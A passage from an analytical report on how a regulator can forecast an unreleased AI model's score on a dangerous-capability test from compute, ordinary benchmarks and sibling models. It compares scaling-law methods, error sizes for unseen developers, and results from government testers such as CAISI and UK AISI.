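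A regulator could make good use of an experiment by Maia Polo and colleagues, who predicted Llama 3 70B's score on HumanEval with that model left out of the data. First they fitted Sloth to the standard leaderboards. Then they fitted a logistic curve from the estimated skills to HumanEval scores, using other models that had taken the test. Finally they used Sloth to estimate the 70B model's skills from its size, number of training tokens and family intercept, and read its score off the curve. The prediction was reasonably accurate. If B has released a small model and kept a large one private, the regulator could likewise run ordinary benchmarks on the small one and forecast the large one's score on the decisive test, without any of B's models taking that test. But B would have to disclose the large model's size and training tokens, and to have used the same recipe for both models. Maia Polo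 and colleagues also warn that the most accurate version of Sloth, in which a neural network learns the shape of the curve, may not extrapolate to a model very different from those in the data.

### Forecasts from early in training

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the lowest error among the successors. It replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained to forecast the rest of a training run from its beginning. The data came from 144 open training runs, covering six model sizes (90 million to 1 billion parameters) and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks at many points during training.

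For a new run, the network needs the model's scores on the target task over the first 20% of training and the probability that the model currently assigns to each of 256,000 words of ordinary text. Using whole words avoids the tokenizer problem that makes companies' losses hard to compare. The network's forecasts of scores over the remaining 80% of training had a mean absolute error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws that predict scores from average loss. The comparison favoured the logistic laws, because Hu and colleagues gave them the true loss at every later point, which a real forecaster would have to estimate.

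The tests held out whole families. The network's training data included neither the Pythia models, which go up to 12 billion parameters, nor OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which isn't a pure transformer, the standard design for language models. The network still did well on both, while the logistic laws' errors were around four times as large as on repeats of familiar runs. A fitted formula that works well on the recipes it was fitted to can therefore fail badly on a new one, even with the exact loss as input.

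But the network can predict the scores of unfamiliar model families because it is given their early scores on the same test. Hu and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the improvement over logistic laws comes from using the run's own early scores with a flexible model, and only about 10% from the word-by-word probabilities. To predict the score of a finished model that nobody has tested, the regulator would have to run the decisive test on copies saved during training, and anyone with that much access could simply test the finished model. The method would be more useful for an ongoing run. If B agreed to testing early in training, the regulator could get a warning before the model reached the trigger.

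The 1.99-point error is also less impressive than it looks, because the models are small and their scores don't vary much. On MMLU, always guessing the average score of the training models gives an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic laws and 2.0 for the neural network. These errors therefore aren't comparable to the 18-point average error that Owen found on individual BIG-Bench tasks, for models whose scores varied far more. The tasks in this test are all multiple-choice or similar, and Hu and colleagues warn that tasks in which a model writes its own answer may behave differently.

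The network also gives a range with each forecast. Ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. After seeing the first fifth of two runs, the network correctly predicted which would finish ahead 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws.

### Predicting a hidden test

Kearns compares observational scaling laws with a new method on the task the laws are meant for, filling a gap in a table of scores. The table covers 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. Kearns hid one part at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models that did worst on the hidden part to learn how those abilities relate to scores on that part, and predicted the scores of the best 20%.

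The alternative, which Kearns calls structured capabilities, uses factor analysis instead of principal components and treats a model's number of parameters as a cause of its abilities. Kearns expected principal components to absorb some of the noise specific to each test and so predict new tests less well. A third method used only the number of parameters. The table shows the mean squared errors on the best 20% of models, for a few of the hidden tests and on average. Kearns measured the errors on a transformed scale, so they are useful only for comparing the methods.

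| Hidden test | Structured capabilities | Observational scaling law | Size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a table | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Logical deduction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.33 |
| Navigate | 0.50 | 1.26 | 3.93 |
| Web of lies | 4.84 | 5.50 | 7.08 |
| Temporal sequences | 5.88 | 10.09 | 25.29 |
| **Average of all 19** | 1.16 | 1.47 | 3.56 |

Both methods that use ordinary scores easily beat size alone. Kearns presents the structured model as the better of the two, but the evidence for that is weak. It did better on 12 of the 19 hidden tests, and the difference in average error isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap comes from one test, Temporal sequences. Without it, the average error would be 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for the other method.

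The variation in error from test to test matters more to a regulator than the choice of method. The observational law's error was about a hundred times as large on Temporal sequences as on Penguins in a table. The penguin questions ask models to look up facts in a short list, and another part of the benchmark asks for nearly the same thing about coloured objects. Scores on the two have a rank correlation of 0.93, so one largely predicts the other. Web of lies correlates much more weakly with some other parts, as low as 0.11 in one case. A method's average error over many hidden tests is therefore a poor guide to its error on the test the regulator cares about, unless the regulator knows whether any of the rival's ordinary tests resembles it.

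Kearns held out tests and the strongest scores, but never a whole model family. The 4,395 models come from only 64 architectures, so most of the held-out scores probably belonged to models with close relatives among the other 80%. The results therefore can't show how well either method would predict scores for a developer whose models were all missing from the data.

### Small, open and mostly untuned

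Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models that are small by current standards. The 47 models in Ruan and colleagues' main fit used at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Kaplan's ceiling for most of the Claude models released in 2026, 10²⁶ FLOP, is about 1,200 times as high. Hu and colleagues trained their network on models of up to a billion parameters. Kearns's leaderboard covers larger models, but its organisers closed it in March 2025, saying that its benchmarks didn't assess the reasoning and agentic abilities that models were gaining.

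Most of Ruan's models, and all of Hu and colleagues' training runs, are base models, which have had no reinforcement learning. That probably makes the link between ordinary scores and the target look more stable than it is for finished products. A developer that uses heavy reinforcement learning on mathematics can raise its model's ordinary maths scores without raising the target skill that β links to them. The agent tests are the main check on this because they use tuned models, and three components explained 98.6% of the variance in those tests. But GPT-4 and Claude 2 date from 2023, and the tuned models in that fit had mostly been trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, well before developers began the large-scale reinforcement learning that distinguished o1 from GPT-4o.

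## How large is the error for a developer the method has never seen?

An observational scaling law gives two models with the same ordinary scores the same forecast, whoever built them. The methods based on compute and loss also treat developers as interchangeable. Developers differ, so the error in the forecast for B will depend on how unusual B is. A regulator can't observe that error in advance, but can estimate its likely size by forecasting other developers' scores as if nobody had tested their models.

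### Three parts of a miss

Measure the miss in logits, as the real score minus the predicted one. For a model from family f on benchmark b, it has three parts:

miss = u_f + v_fb + e.

u_f is the family's constant offset, which shifts all of its scores by the same amount. In a compute regression, a family with an unusually efficient recipe has a positive u_f. v_fb is the family-by-benchmark offset, a further shift on one benchmark only, perhaps because the developer trained hard for that kind of task. e is noise, which differs from one model or test run to the next.

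Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model. The slope of the underlying law is a fixed effect, the same for every family. The two offsets are random effects, treated as draws from bell curves. The analyst can estimate a family's offsets directly if the data include that family, but otherwise knows only how widely such offsets tend to vary.

Some of the noise comes from the limited number of tasks. A model that solves half of all tasks of a certain kind will typically score about 5 points above or below 50% on a test of 100 such tasks. Test conditions add more noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) that repeating a test with identical prompts can move a score by 1 to 3 points, and running it with different testing software can move it by more than 5.

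*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the equation to a leaderboard of nine agent benchmarks, adding terms for the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. In this analysis, only the model's constant term carries over to a new benchmark. Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces the error from the choice of tasks but does not shrink the model's offset on that benchmark.

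How much each part of the error matters depends on what the regulator knows about B. In an invented example, the constant offset has a standard deviation of 0.6 logits, the benchmark offset 0.4 and the noise 0.3.

- If nobody has tested any of B's models on anything, the typical miss is √(0.36 + 0.16 + 0.09) ≈ 0.78 logits. Around a forecast of 50%, that is 19 points.
- If B's model has scores on ten ordinary benchmarks, their average miss gives a good estimate of the constant offset. The typical miss on the decisive test falls to 0.52 logits, or 13 points. A hundred ordinary benchmarks would only reduce it to 0.50.
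- If a sibling of B's model has taken the decisive test, the regulator can correct the forecast by the sibling's miss. Both offsets cancel and only the noise of the two models remains, about 0.42 logits, or 10 points.

Ordinary scores can't reveal the benchmark offset, however many of them B publishes.

### Why random tests flatter a method

Researchers usually check a method by hiding some scores at random, fitting it to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. If the hidden score is GPT-5's on GPQA Diamond, the method can still estimate the constant offset from GPT-5's other scores. The remaining data probably also include other OpenAI models' scores on GPQA Diamond, from which a flexible method can learn the benchmark offset. A regulator forecasting a new developer's score on a new test has neither kind of score.

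Even with this help, the errors aren't small. In a tenfold random test, the single-capability formula of Ho and colleagues had a mean squared error of 0.0098, a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. When they compared predicted with actual scores on each benchmark, the average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. An R² of 0.71 means that the typical miss is √(1 − 0.71), or 54%, of the miss from always guessing the benchmark's average. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical miss is about 11 points with an R² of 0.71 and about 9 with an R² of 0.81. These figures describe the scores used to fit the formula, and a new test of a dangerous skill may well have fewer than 25 scores.

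Zeng and Papailiopoulos report smaller errors from a table of 84 recent models and 133 benchmarks. Their method, BenchPress, works in logits and describes each model by two numbers. Its median error on randomly hidden scores was 4.6 points. They also ran a more realistic test on 27 newly released models. For each one, BenchPress used five of the model's scores and otherwise only data from before that model's release. The median error rose slightly, to 4.83 points.

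This is good evidence that a handful of a new release's scores can predict the rest. It is weaker evidence for a new developer, because a new release may have older models from the same developer in the table, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos list the availability of similar models among the factors that make a prediction reliable. A median also doesn't show the largest errors, which matter most to a regulator.

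Zhu re-estimates the factors and the averages used to standardise scores without the held-out models, which prevents a subtler form of data leakage. But Zhu splits the data by model rather than by developer, so other models from the same developer can still influence a held-out model's forecast.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compares the two kinds of test most directly. Smola assumes that a new model has scores on five benchmarks and predicts its other scores with a linear formula learned from other models. One version of the test holds out a random tenth of the models. The other holds out all models that share a name such as GPT, Claude or Llama, so each held-out group is closer to a developer than to a single recipe. The last column of the table converts the two R² values into the change in the typical error.

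| Source of the scores | Groups | R², random models held out | R², whole group held out | Change in typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU's 57 subjects | 8 | 0.919 | 0.899 | +12% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 9 | 0.736 | 0.726 | +2% |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data | 11 | 0.475 | 0.369 | +10% |
| HELM Lite, a Stanford test suite | 6 | 0.719 | 0.382 | +48% |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 9 | 0.614 | 0.663 | −7% |
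| HELM Classic, an older version | 4 | 0.541 | 0.683 | −17% |

Predictions got worse for unseen groups in eight of the study's eleven tables, stayed the same in one and improved in two. The error grew only slightly for MMLU, whose subjects are so similar that a group can't have much of an offset on any one of them. Smola thinks the true increase is larger, because fine-tuned copies of a held-out model stay in the data if their names don't reveal their origin. The two improvements may not mean much, since Smola compares an average over groups with a pooled figure. On Epoch AI's data, the most varied of these tables, the R² for unseen groups was 0.369, so using five known scores reduced the typical error by only about a fifth compared with guessing the average.

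Accuracy also varies widely between developers, which the averages don't show. On the combined leaderboards, the R² was 0.80 for GPT models but 0.56 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini. In an earlier, smaller version of the BenchPress table, it was −0.13 for Claude and −0.26 for Llama. A negative R² means that guessing the average would have been better.

Differences between the two studies may explain why this result seems inconsistent with a median miss of under 5 points. They used different prediction methods and different versions of the table, and a median doesn't reflect the size of the large misses that dominate R². Smola's linear formula was also fitted to too few models with overlapping scores. The correlations estimated by one version of the method implied an R² of 0.76 on new models, but its actual R² was −0.09. So a regulator shouldn't accept a method's own estimate of its accuracy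 without testing the method on models outside the fit.

A forecast can also look more accurate than it is when the models it predicts are newer than those it was fitted to. Smola fitted the method to models in Epoch AI's data from before January 2025 and predicted the later ones with an R² of 0.635. That R² includes credit for predicting that newer models are generally stronger. When Smola measured the errors against the newer models' own average, the R² fell to −0.96. The method had captured the general improvement from 2024 to 2025, which doesn't help a regulator compare A's model with a rival of the same age.

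### Leaving out one developer at a time

In a leave-one-developer-out test, the analyst removes all of one developer's models, including copies that others have fine-tuned. The analyst then refits everything, predicts the removed models' scores and records the signed errors, repeating this for each developer. On any one benchmark, a developer's average signed error estimates the sum of its two offsets, and the scatter around that average estimates the noise.

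The test is informative only if the analyst knows as much about the missing developer as the regulator knows about B. The results from Smola apply to a rival with five ordinary scores, so they don't show how large the error would be for a forecast based on compute alone.

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, ran a small test of this kind on 34 models from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. Amin predicted each model's score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, from its score on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real problems in open-source software. The line through all 34 models is

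GPQA = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench.

A model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified should therefore score about 87% on GPQA Diamond. Amin held out in turn each of the four developers with at least three models:

| Developer | Average size of miss when held out | Average offset from the line through all models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.5 points | +3.1 |
| Google | 7.3 points | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek | 10.6 points | +1.9 |
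| Anthropic | 12.4 points | −6.9 |

For a developer outside the data, GPQA predictions from one coding score miss by 9.2 points on average. Always guessing the average GPQA score would miss by about 9.4 points, if scores roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Amin's correlation of 0.72 and typical error of 8.2 points across the 34 models imply that standard deviation. One coding score may therefore have been almost useless for predicting science ability for such a developer. A forecast from several ordinary scores should do better, but Amin tested only this pair of benchmarks.

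The offsets also change between releases. Anthropic's average of −6.9 includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 13.1 points below the line, and Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 3 points above it. DeepSeek's models went from 11.2 points above the line with V2.5 to 4.7 points below it with V3.2. A regulator who corrected V3.2's forecast with V2.5's offset would have overestimated its score by about 16 points.

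Some of the movement comes from elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's best performance, rather than from training. Amin found that GPT-5.4 moved by 7.8 points relative to the line between its standard and highest reasoning settings. The effect of elicitation can be as large as the difference between two developers.

Amin also gives a 95% prediction interval of 16.2 points either side of the line, and all five models released after the data were frozen fell inside it. But a model can easily fall inside an interval 32 points wide, and the fit behind this one included every developer's models.

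The number of developers limits how much such a test can show. Amin has 34 models, but the leave-one-out result comes from only four developers. With four values as scattered as these, a 95% confidence interval for the average miss runs from about 5 to 14 points. Adding a thousand Claude and GPT models would make the estimated offsets for Anthropic and OpenAI very precise but leave B's just as uncertain.

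The fewer developers the regulator has data on, the wider the prediction interval for a new one has to be. Under the standard formula for predicting one new draw from a bell curve, a 90% interval would extend 1.64 standard deviations either side of the average if the regulator knew the spread of offsets exactly. With the offsets of ten developers, it has to extend 1.9 estimated standard deviations, and with four it has to extend 2.6. The formula assumes that the new developer is a random draw from the same pool as the others, but a developer with different data, fewer chips or different customers may not belong to that pool. Smola declined to calculate intervals for the held-out groups because families are "few and not exchangeable".

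### Developers whose public scores misled

Ho and colleagues' single-capability formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, in which models work out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Errors like these, which depend on both the model family and the benchmark, are part of the pattern that Epoch AI nicknamed Claudiness. Ho and colleagues call them weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise their models for different things.

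Government testers have since measured such offsets under controlled conditions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) judged it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The gap depends heavily on the benchmark:

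| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition maths | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 | competition maths | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition maths | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | expert science problems | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate science questions | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software problems | 74% | 79% | −5 |
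| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench | translating programs between languages | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | −17 |

A regulator who had seen only the maths and science results would have judged V4 equal to Opus 4.6 and overestimated its score by 14 to 17 points on each of the last three tests. In logits, these errors are between 0.6 and 0.7, larger than the benchmark offset in the invented example above.

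CAISI reproduced the GPQA Diamond score that DeepSeek had reported, and the gap came from which benchmarks each side used. CAISI had committed to its list before seeing any results, and two of its tests, PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 questions, aren't public. V4 may have done worse on those two because DeepSeek had tuned it to well-known tests or because it is weaker at those tasks, and the scores alone don't show which. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. If so, the public index understates how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

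A similar gap appeared two months later. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public coding test SWE-bench Verified (75% against 87%) and by 19 points on the private test PortBench (42% against 61%). CAISI could again reproduce some of the developer's published scores, this time on GPQA Diamond and a maths test. To match Z.ai's conditions on the maths tests, it had to use a prompt that the company recommends, and without that prompt the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

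The error may be larger than average for a developer the method has never seen. Ho and colleagues fitted capability separately on benchmarks that leading developers report and on benchmarks they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of frontier progress, but a difference that size could easily have arisen by chance.

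For a regulator worried about a trigger, the more dangerous case is a model that scores above its forecast. CAISI's results include a clear example involving two American companies. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%, a gap of 0.46 logits. Opus 4.8 scored 61% on PortBench, so a regulator who assumed the same gap there would have predicted 49% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 78%, 29 points higher.

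The standard errors of these scores are 1.5 to 4 points, far too small to explain the prediction error. Test conditions may explain some of it. CAISI finds that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and output length limits. If the length limits hurt GPT-5.5 more than Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5's coding score was an unfair starting point for the prediction. A regulator relying on published scores would face the same problem without knowing it.

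### Scores near 0% and 100%

A benchmark works like a sensor with a limited range. A kitchen scale can't weigh a truck or a grain of sand, and a benchmark can't distinguish between models that find all of its tasks too easy or too hard. Under the logistic formula, where α is the benchmark's slope, a small error in a score produces an error in capability of

error in C = error in score ÷ (α × score × (1 − score)).

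The product score × (1 − score) is 0.25 at a score of 50% but 0.0475 at 95%, so the same error in the score produces a capability error about five times as large. If a score of 50% on some benchmark places a model within 0.75 points on Epoch AI's index, a score of 95% places it only within about 4 points, or more than three months of frontier progress. (Scores usually scatter less near the ends, so the real ratio is somewhat smaller.)

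In CAISI's maths results, Claude Mythos Preview and DeepSeek V4 both scored about 95% on the SMT 2025 test, although Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench and V4 scored 44%. The standard error of V4's score was 1.3 points on the maths test and 5.4 on PortBench, but in logits the maths score was less precise, with an error of 0.32 against 0.22.

For this reason, Epoch AI calculates its index for a field only for models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks. A regulator could apply the same rule to the ordinary scores used to forecast B, since three maths results of 96%, for example, would give little information about B's maths ability.

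When a forecaster predicts a score from capability, errors in percentage points shrink near 0% and 100%, so a low average error may only mean that the method was tested on very easy or very hard benchmarks. Suppose every model so far has scored under 5% on a dangerous-skill test, and a method has predicted those scores to within 2 points. It could still miss by more than 20 points when a model reaches the steep part of the curve relating capability to score. Reporting the errors in logits would give an earlier warning.

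### A worked interval

The following inputs to a combined estimate are assumed, and a real case would need measured ones. On the decisive test, the slope α is 3, so one unit of capability on Ho and colleagues' scale adds 3 logits. The regulator's central estimate for B's model is 50%, or 0 logits, and the trigger is 60%, or 0.41 logits. The residual spread, which combines B's offset on this benchmark with noise, has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Around 50%, that is about 12 percentage points, slightly more than the 9 to 10 points in the tests by Ho and colleagues and by Amin.

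If the regulator knows only B's compute, we can use 0.39 units as the standard deviation of B's capability, since a tenfold error in training efficiency shifts capability by about that much. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.17 logits, and combining this with the residual spread gives √(1.17² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.27 logits. A 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations, or 2.09 logits, on either side of the central estimate, from 11% to 89%. The trigger is 0.41 logits above the central estimate, or 0.41/1.27 ≈ 0.32 standard deviations, and about 37% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

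If B's model has enough ordinary scores for the regulator to know its capability to within 0.06 units (about 1.5 points on Epoch AI's public index), the same steps give a much narrower interval. The third row of the table assumes that the regulator knows the capability exactly. The last row assumes that a sibling has taken the decisive test and that its result halves the residual spread.

| What the regulator knows | Uncertainty in capability | Total uncertainty, in logits | 90% interval | Chance that B reaches 60% |
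|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 0.39 | 1.27 | 11% to 89% | 37% |
| Capability, from ordinary scores | 0.06 | 0.53 | 29% to 71% | 22% |
| Capability, exactly | 0 | 0.50 | 31% to 69% | 21% |
| Capability, and a sibling's score on the decisive test | 0.06 | 0.31 | 38% to 62% | 9% |

Predicting from ordinary test scores instead of compute cuts the uncertainty by more than half. Adding more ordinary tests then barely reduces it, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is residual spread.

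The chance of crossing the trigger decreases down the table only because the central estimate is below it. If the estimate were 70%, the chance would be 64% with compute alone and 80% with ordinary scores. A slope of 1.5 would narrow the interval from compute alone to 22–78%, because the same mistake about efficiency would move the score less.

The intervals are also too narrow if the residual spread is estimated from only a few developers. If the regulator had estimated it by leaving out each of four developers in turn, the multiplier would be about 2.6 instead of 1.64, and the interval from ordinary scores would widen from 29–71% to about 20–80%.

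## Can dangerous capabilities be predicted from general scores?

Once a regulator has B's ordinary scores, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from B's offset on the decisive test. That offset is likely to be small if the dangerous skill closely tracks general ability. Ordinary benchmarks mostly cover mathematics, coding and academic knowledge, while capability triggers concern hacking, weapons and the automation of AI research. Researchers need models tested on both to measure how closely dangerous skills track general ability.

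### From an index to hours of work

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, is a rough guide to how much software and AI research work the model could take over. Testers estimate it from a logistic curve fitted to the model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

Ho and colleagues checked whether their general index predicts this number. They randomly chose about 60% of the models METR had measured and fitted a straight line from capability C to the logarithm of the time horizon. On the other 40%, the line's predictions had an R² of 0.85. They also tested, one at a time, the 18 benchmarks that had enough models in common with METR's data, and the median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², although its software tasks might make it seem the obvious choice.

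The fitted line is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

GPT-5, with a capability (C) of 2.65, has a forecast horizon of about three hours. Because the horizon grows exponentially with C, an error of 0.1 in C, or about two months of frontier progress, changes the forecast by 45%. With an R² of 0.85, the typical error is 39% as large as the error from always guessing the average. If the models' horizons typically differ from the average by a factor of 4.5, the forecasts are still typically off by a factor of about 1.8.

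A real forecast missed by about that much. In December 2025 Epoch AI used its public index to predict time horizons for three new models, and the website Aigazine reported the results along with an R² of 0.92. METR later measured all three:

| Model | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 1.7 |
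| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | 1.9 |

All three predictions were within a factor of two of the measured horizon, which is good for a quantity that has grown from minutes to hours in a few years. But the model with the longest predicted horizon had the shortest measured one. A regulator who had tested GPT-5.2 and used the index to judge Gemini 3 Pro would have wrongly concluded that Gemini was better at long tasks.

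One reason may be that the relationship isn't linear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises in a nearly straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A line fitted partly to models in the flat stretch will be too steep for the strongest models.

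Checking such forecasts has also become harder. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the test is nearly saturated. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* forecasts 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7, using a line that fit earlier models with an R² of over 0.99. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so they can't confirm that the fit holds for Opus 4.7. When Opus 4.8 came out, Anthropic calculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25. The values for older models also shifted, and the same forecaster had to refit the line, as *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* describes. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that capabilities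 relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

### Forecasts that have come due

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* in February 2025. The paper forecasts scores on three agent benchmarks close to the usual triggers: SWE-bench Verified for software, Cybench for hacking challenges, and RE-Bench for machine learning research.

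The method first uses a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. A logistic curve then predicts the benchmark score from the rating. Apollo Research compared six methods on 38 models and chose this one partly because release dates and ratings are public. A regulator who knew a model's rating could skip the first step.

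Apollo Research made low-elicitation forecasts, which assume a basic scaffold, and high-elicitation forecasts, which use the best publicly reported results. For January 2026, it forecast 54% (low) and 87% (high) on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench. For RE-Bench it made only a low-elicitation forecast, 0.73, on a scale where 1 matches a human expert.

The low forecasts were much too low. When CAISI compared seven models around the end of 2025, the best scores were 67% on SWE-bench Verified and 73.5% on Cybench, which was above even the high forecast. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved 79% of SWE-bench Verified with CAISI's basic agent. Apollo Research had expected models with a basic scaffold to reach 90% in January 2028, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 89.6% in CAISI's tests almost two years earlier.

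The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was more accurate. Apollo Research had forecast 87%, and according to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic reported 87.6% for Opus 4.7 in April 2026, three months after the target date. The RE-Bench forecast was hard to prove wrong because its 95% interval for reaching expert level ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

Apollo Research had warned that the forecasts might be too conservative, because nearly all of the models they were based on predated large-scale reinforcement learning. Reasoning models probably closed much of the 33-point gap between the two SWE-bench forecasts by doing on their own what an elaborate scaffold used to do.

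These were also forecasts for the leading model only. In CAISI's comparison, the second-best Cybench score was 49.5%, 24 points behind the best.

### Hazard tests beside general scores

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reported that more capable models scored higher on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, suggesting that such knowledge closely follows general ability. A strong link is expected, however, because the test resembles ordinary knowledge exams. A trigger more often concerns what a model can do over many steps.

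CAISI's results for four models include both a general index and a hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 difficult security challenges. On the index, a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task.

| Model | General index | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 32% |
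| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 32% |

The two columns agree on the order, apart from the tie. A line fitted to the logits of the last three models forecasts 62% for GPT-5.5, nine points too low. The columns agree partly because hacking tests make up a fifth of the general index. CAISI ran only some of the tasks on DeepSeek V4 and estimated the rest of the results with the same kind of statistical model that produces the index.

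The seven-model comparison gives a better idea of which ordinary scores help. The correlation between Cybench and each of four other tests is:

- 0.80 for CVE-Bench, another hacking test
- 0.74 for SWE-bench Verified
- 0.56 for GPQA
- 0.27 for MMLU-Pro

With only seven models, the observed correlation of 0.74 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from zero to above 0.9. Still, the order makes sense because leading models have nearly saturated MMLU-Pro. The two models with the highest MMLU-Pro scores, 89.8% and 90.2%, scored 73.5% and 46.9% on Cybench.

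Even a model's score on one hacking test may poorly predict its score on another. CAISI's July 2026 report gives full results for four models on both CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 known flaws in a web browser's code.

| Model | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 66% | 57% |
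| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 21% |

If nobody had run ExploitBench on GPT-5.5, a line in logits through the other three models would have forecast 66%, 25 points too high. The general scores wouldn't have revealed the error either, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored within 4 points of each other on PortBench, GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience. The UK AI Security Institute's results did agree with the first column. On its expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to the news site The Decoder. Those tasks, like CTF-Archive-Diamond, are self-contained challenges.

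The institute (UK AISI) also has simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for two Chinese models on both kinds of test, and the table shows them beside CAISI's general index. Each cell gives the American model that performed about as well and how much older it was.

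| | General index | Self-contained hacking tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, 6 months | Opus 4.6, 4 months | Opus 4.5, 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5, 8 months | Opus 4.5, 5 months | below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months |

The general index was wrong by only a few months for either model. It underestimated both models on the self-contained tasks and slightly overestimated GLM-5.2 on the network simulation. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

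Models' hacking and software skills have improved at similar rates. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, compared with 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above UK AISI's trend. Even when two skills improve at similar rates across the leading models of each period, a single model may be stronger at one than the other.

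Nearly all of these comparisons are about hacking, and UK AISI warns against generalizing its results to other capabilities. A regulator concerned with biological weapons has much less evidence to use.

### When a developer leaves a skill out

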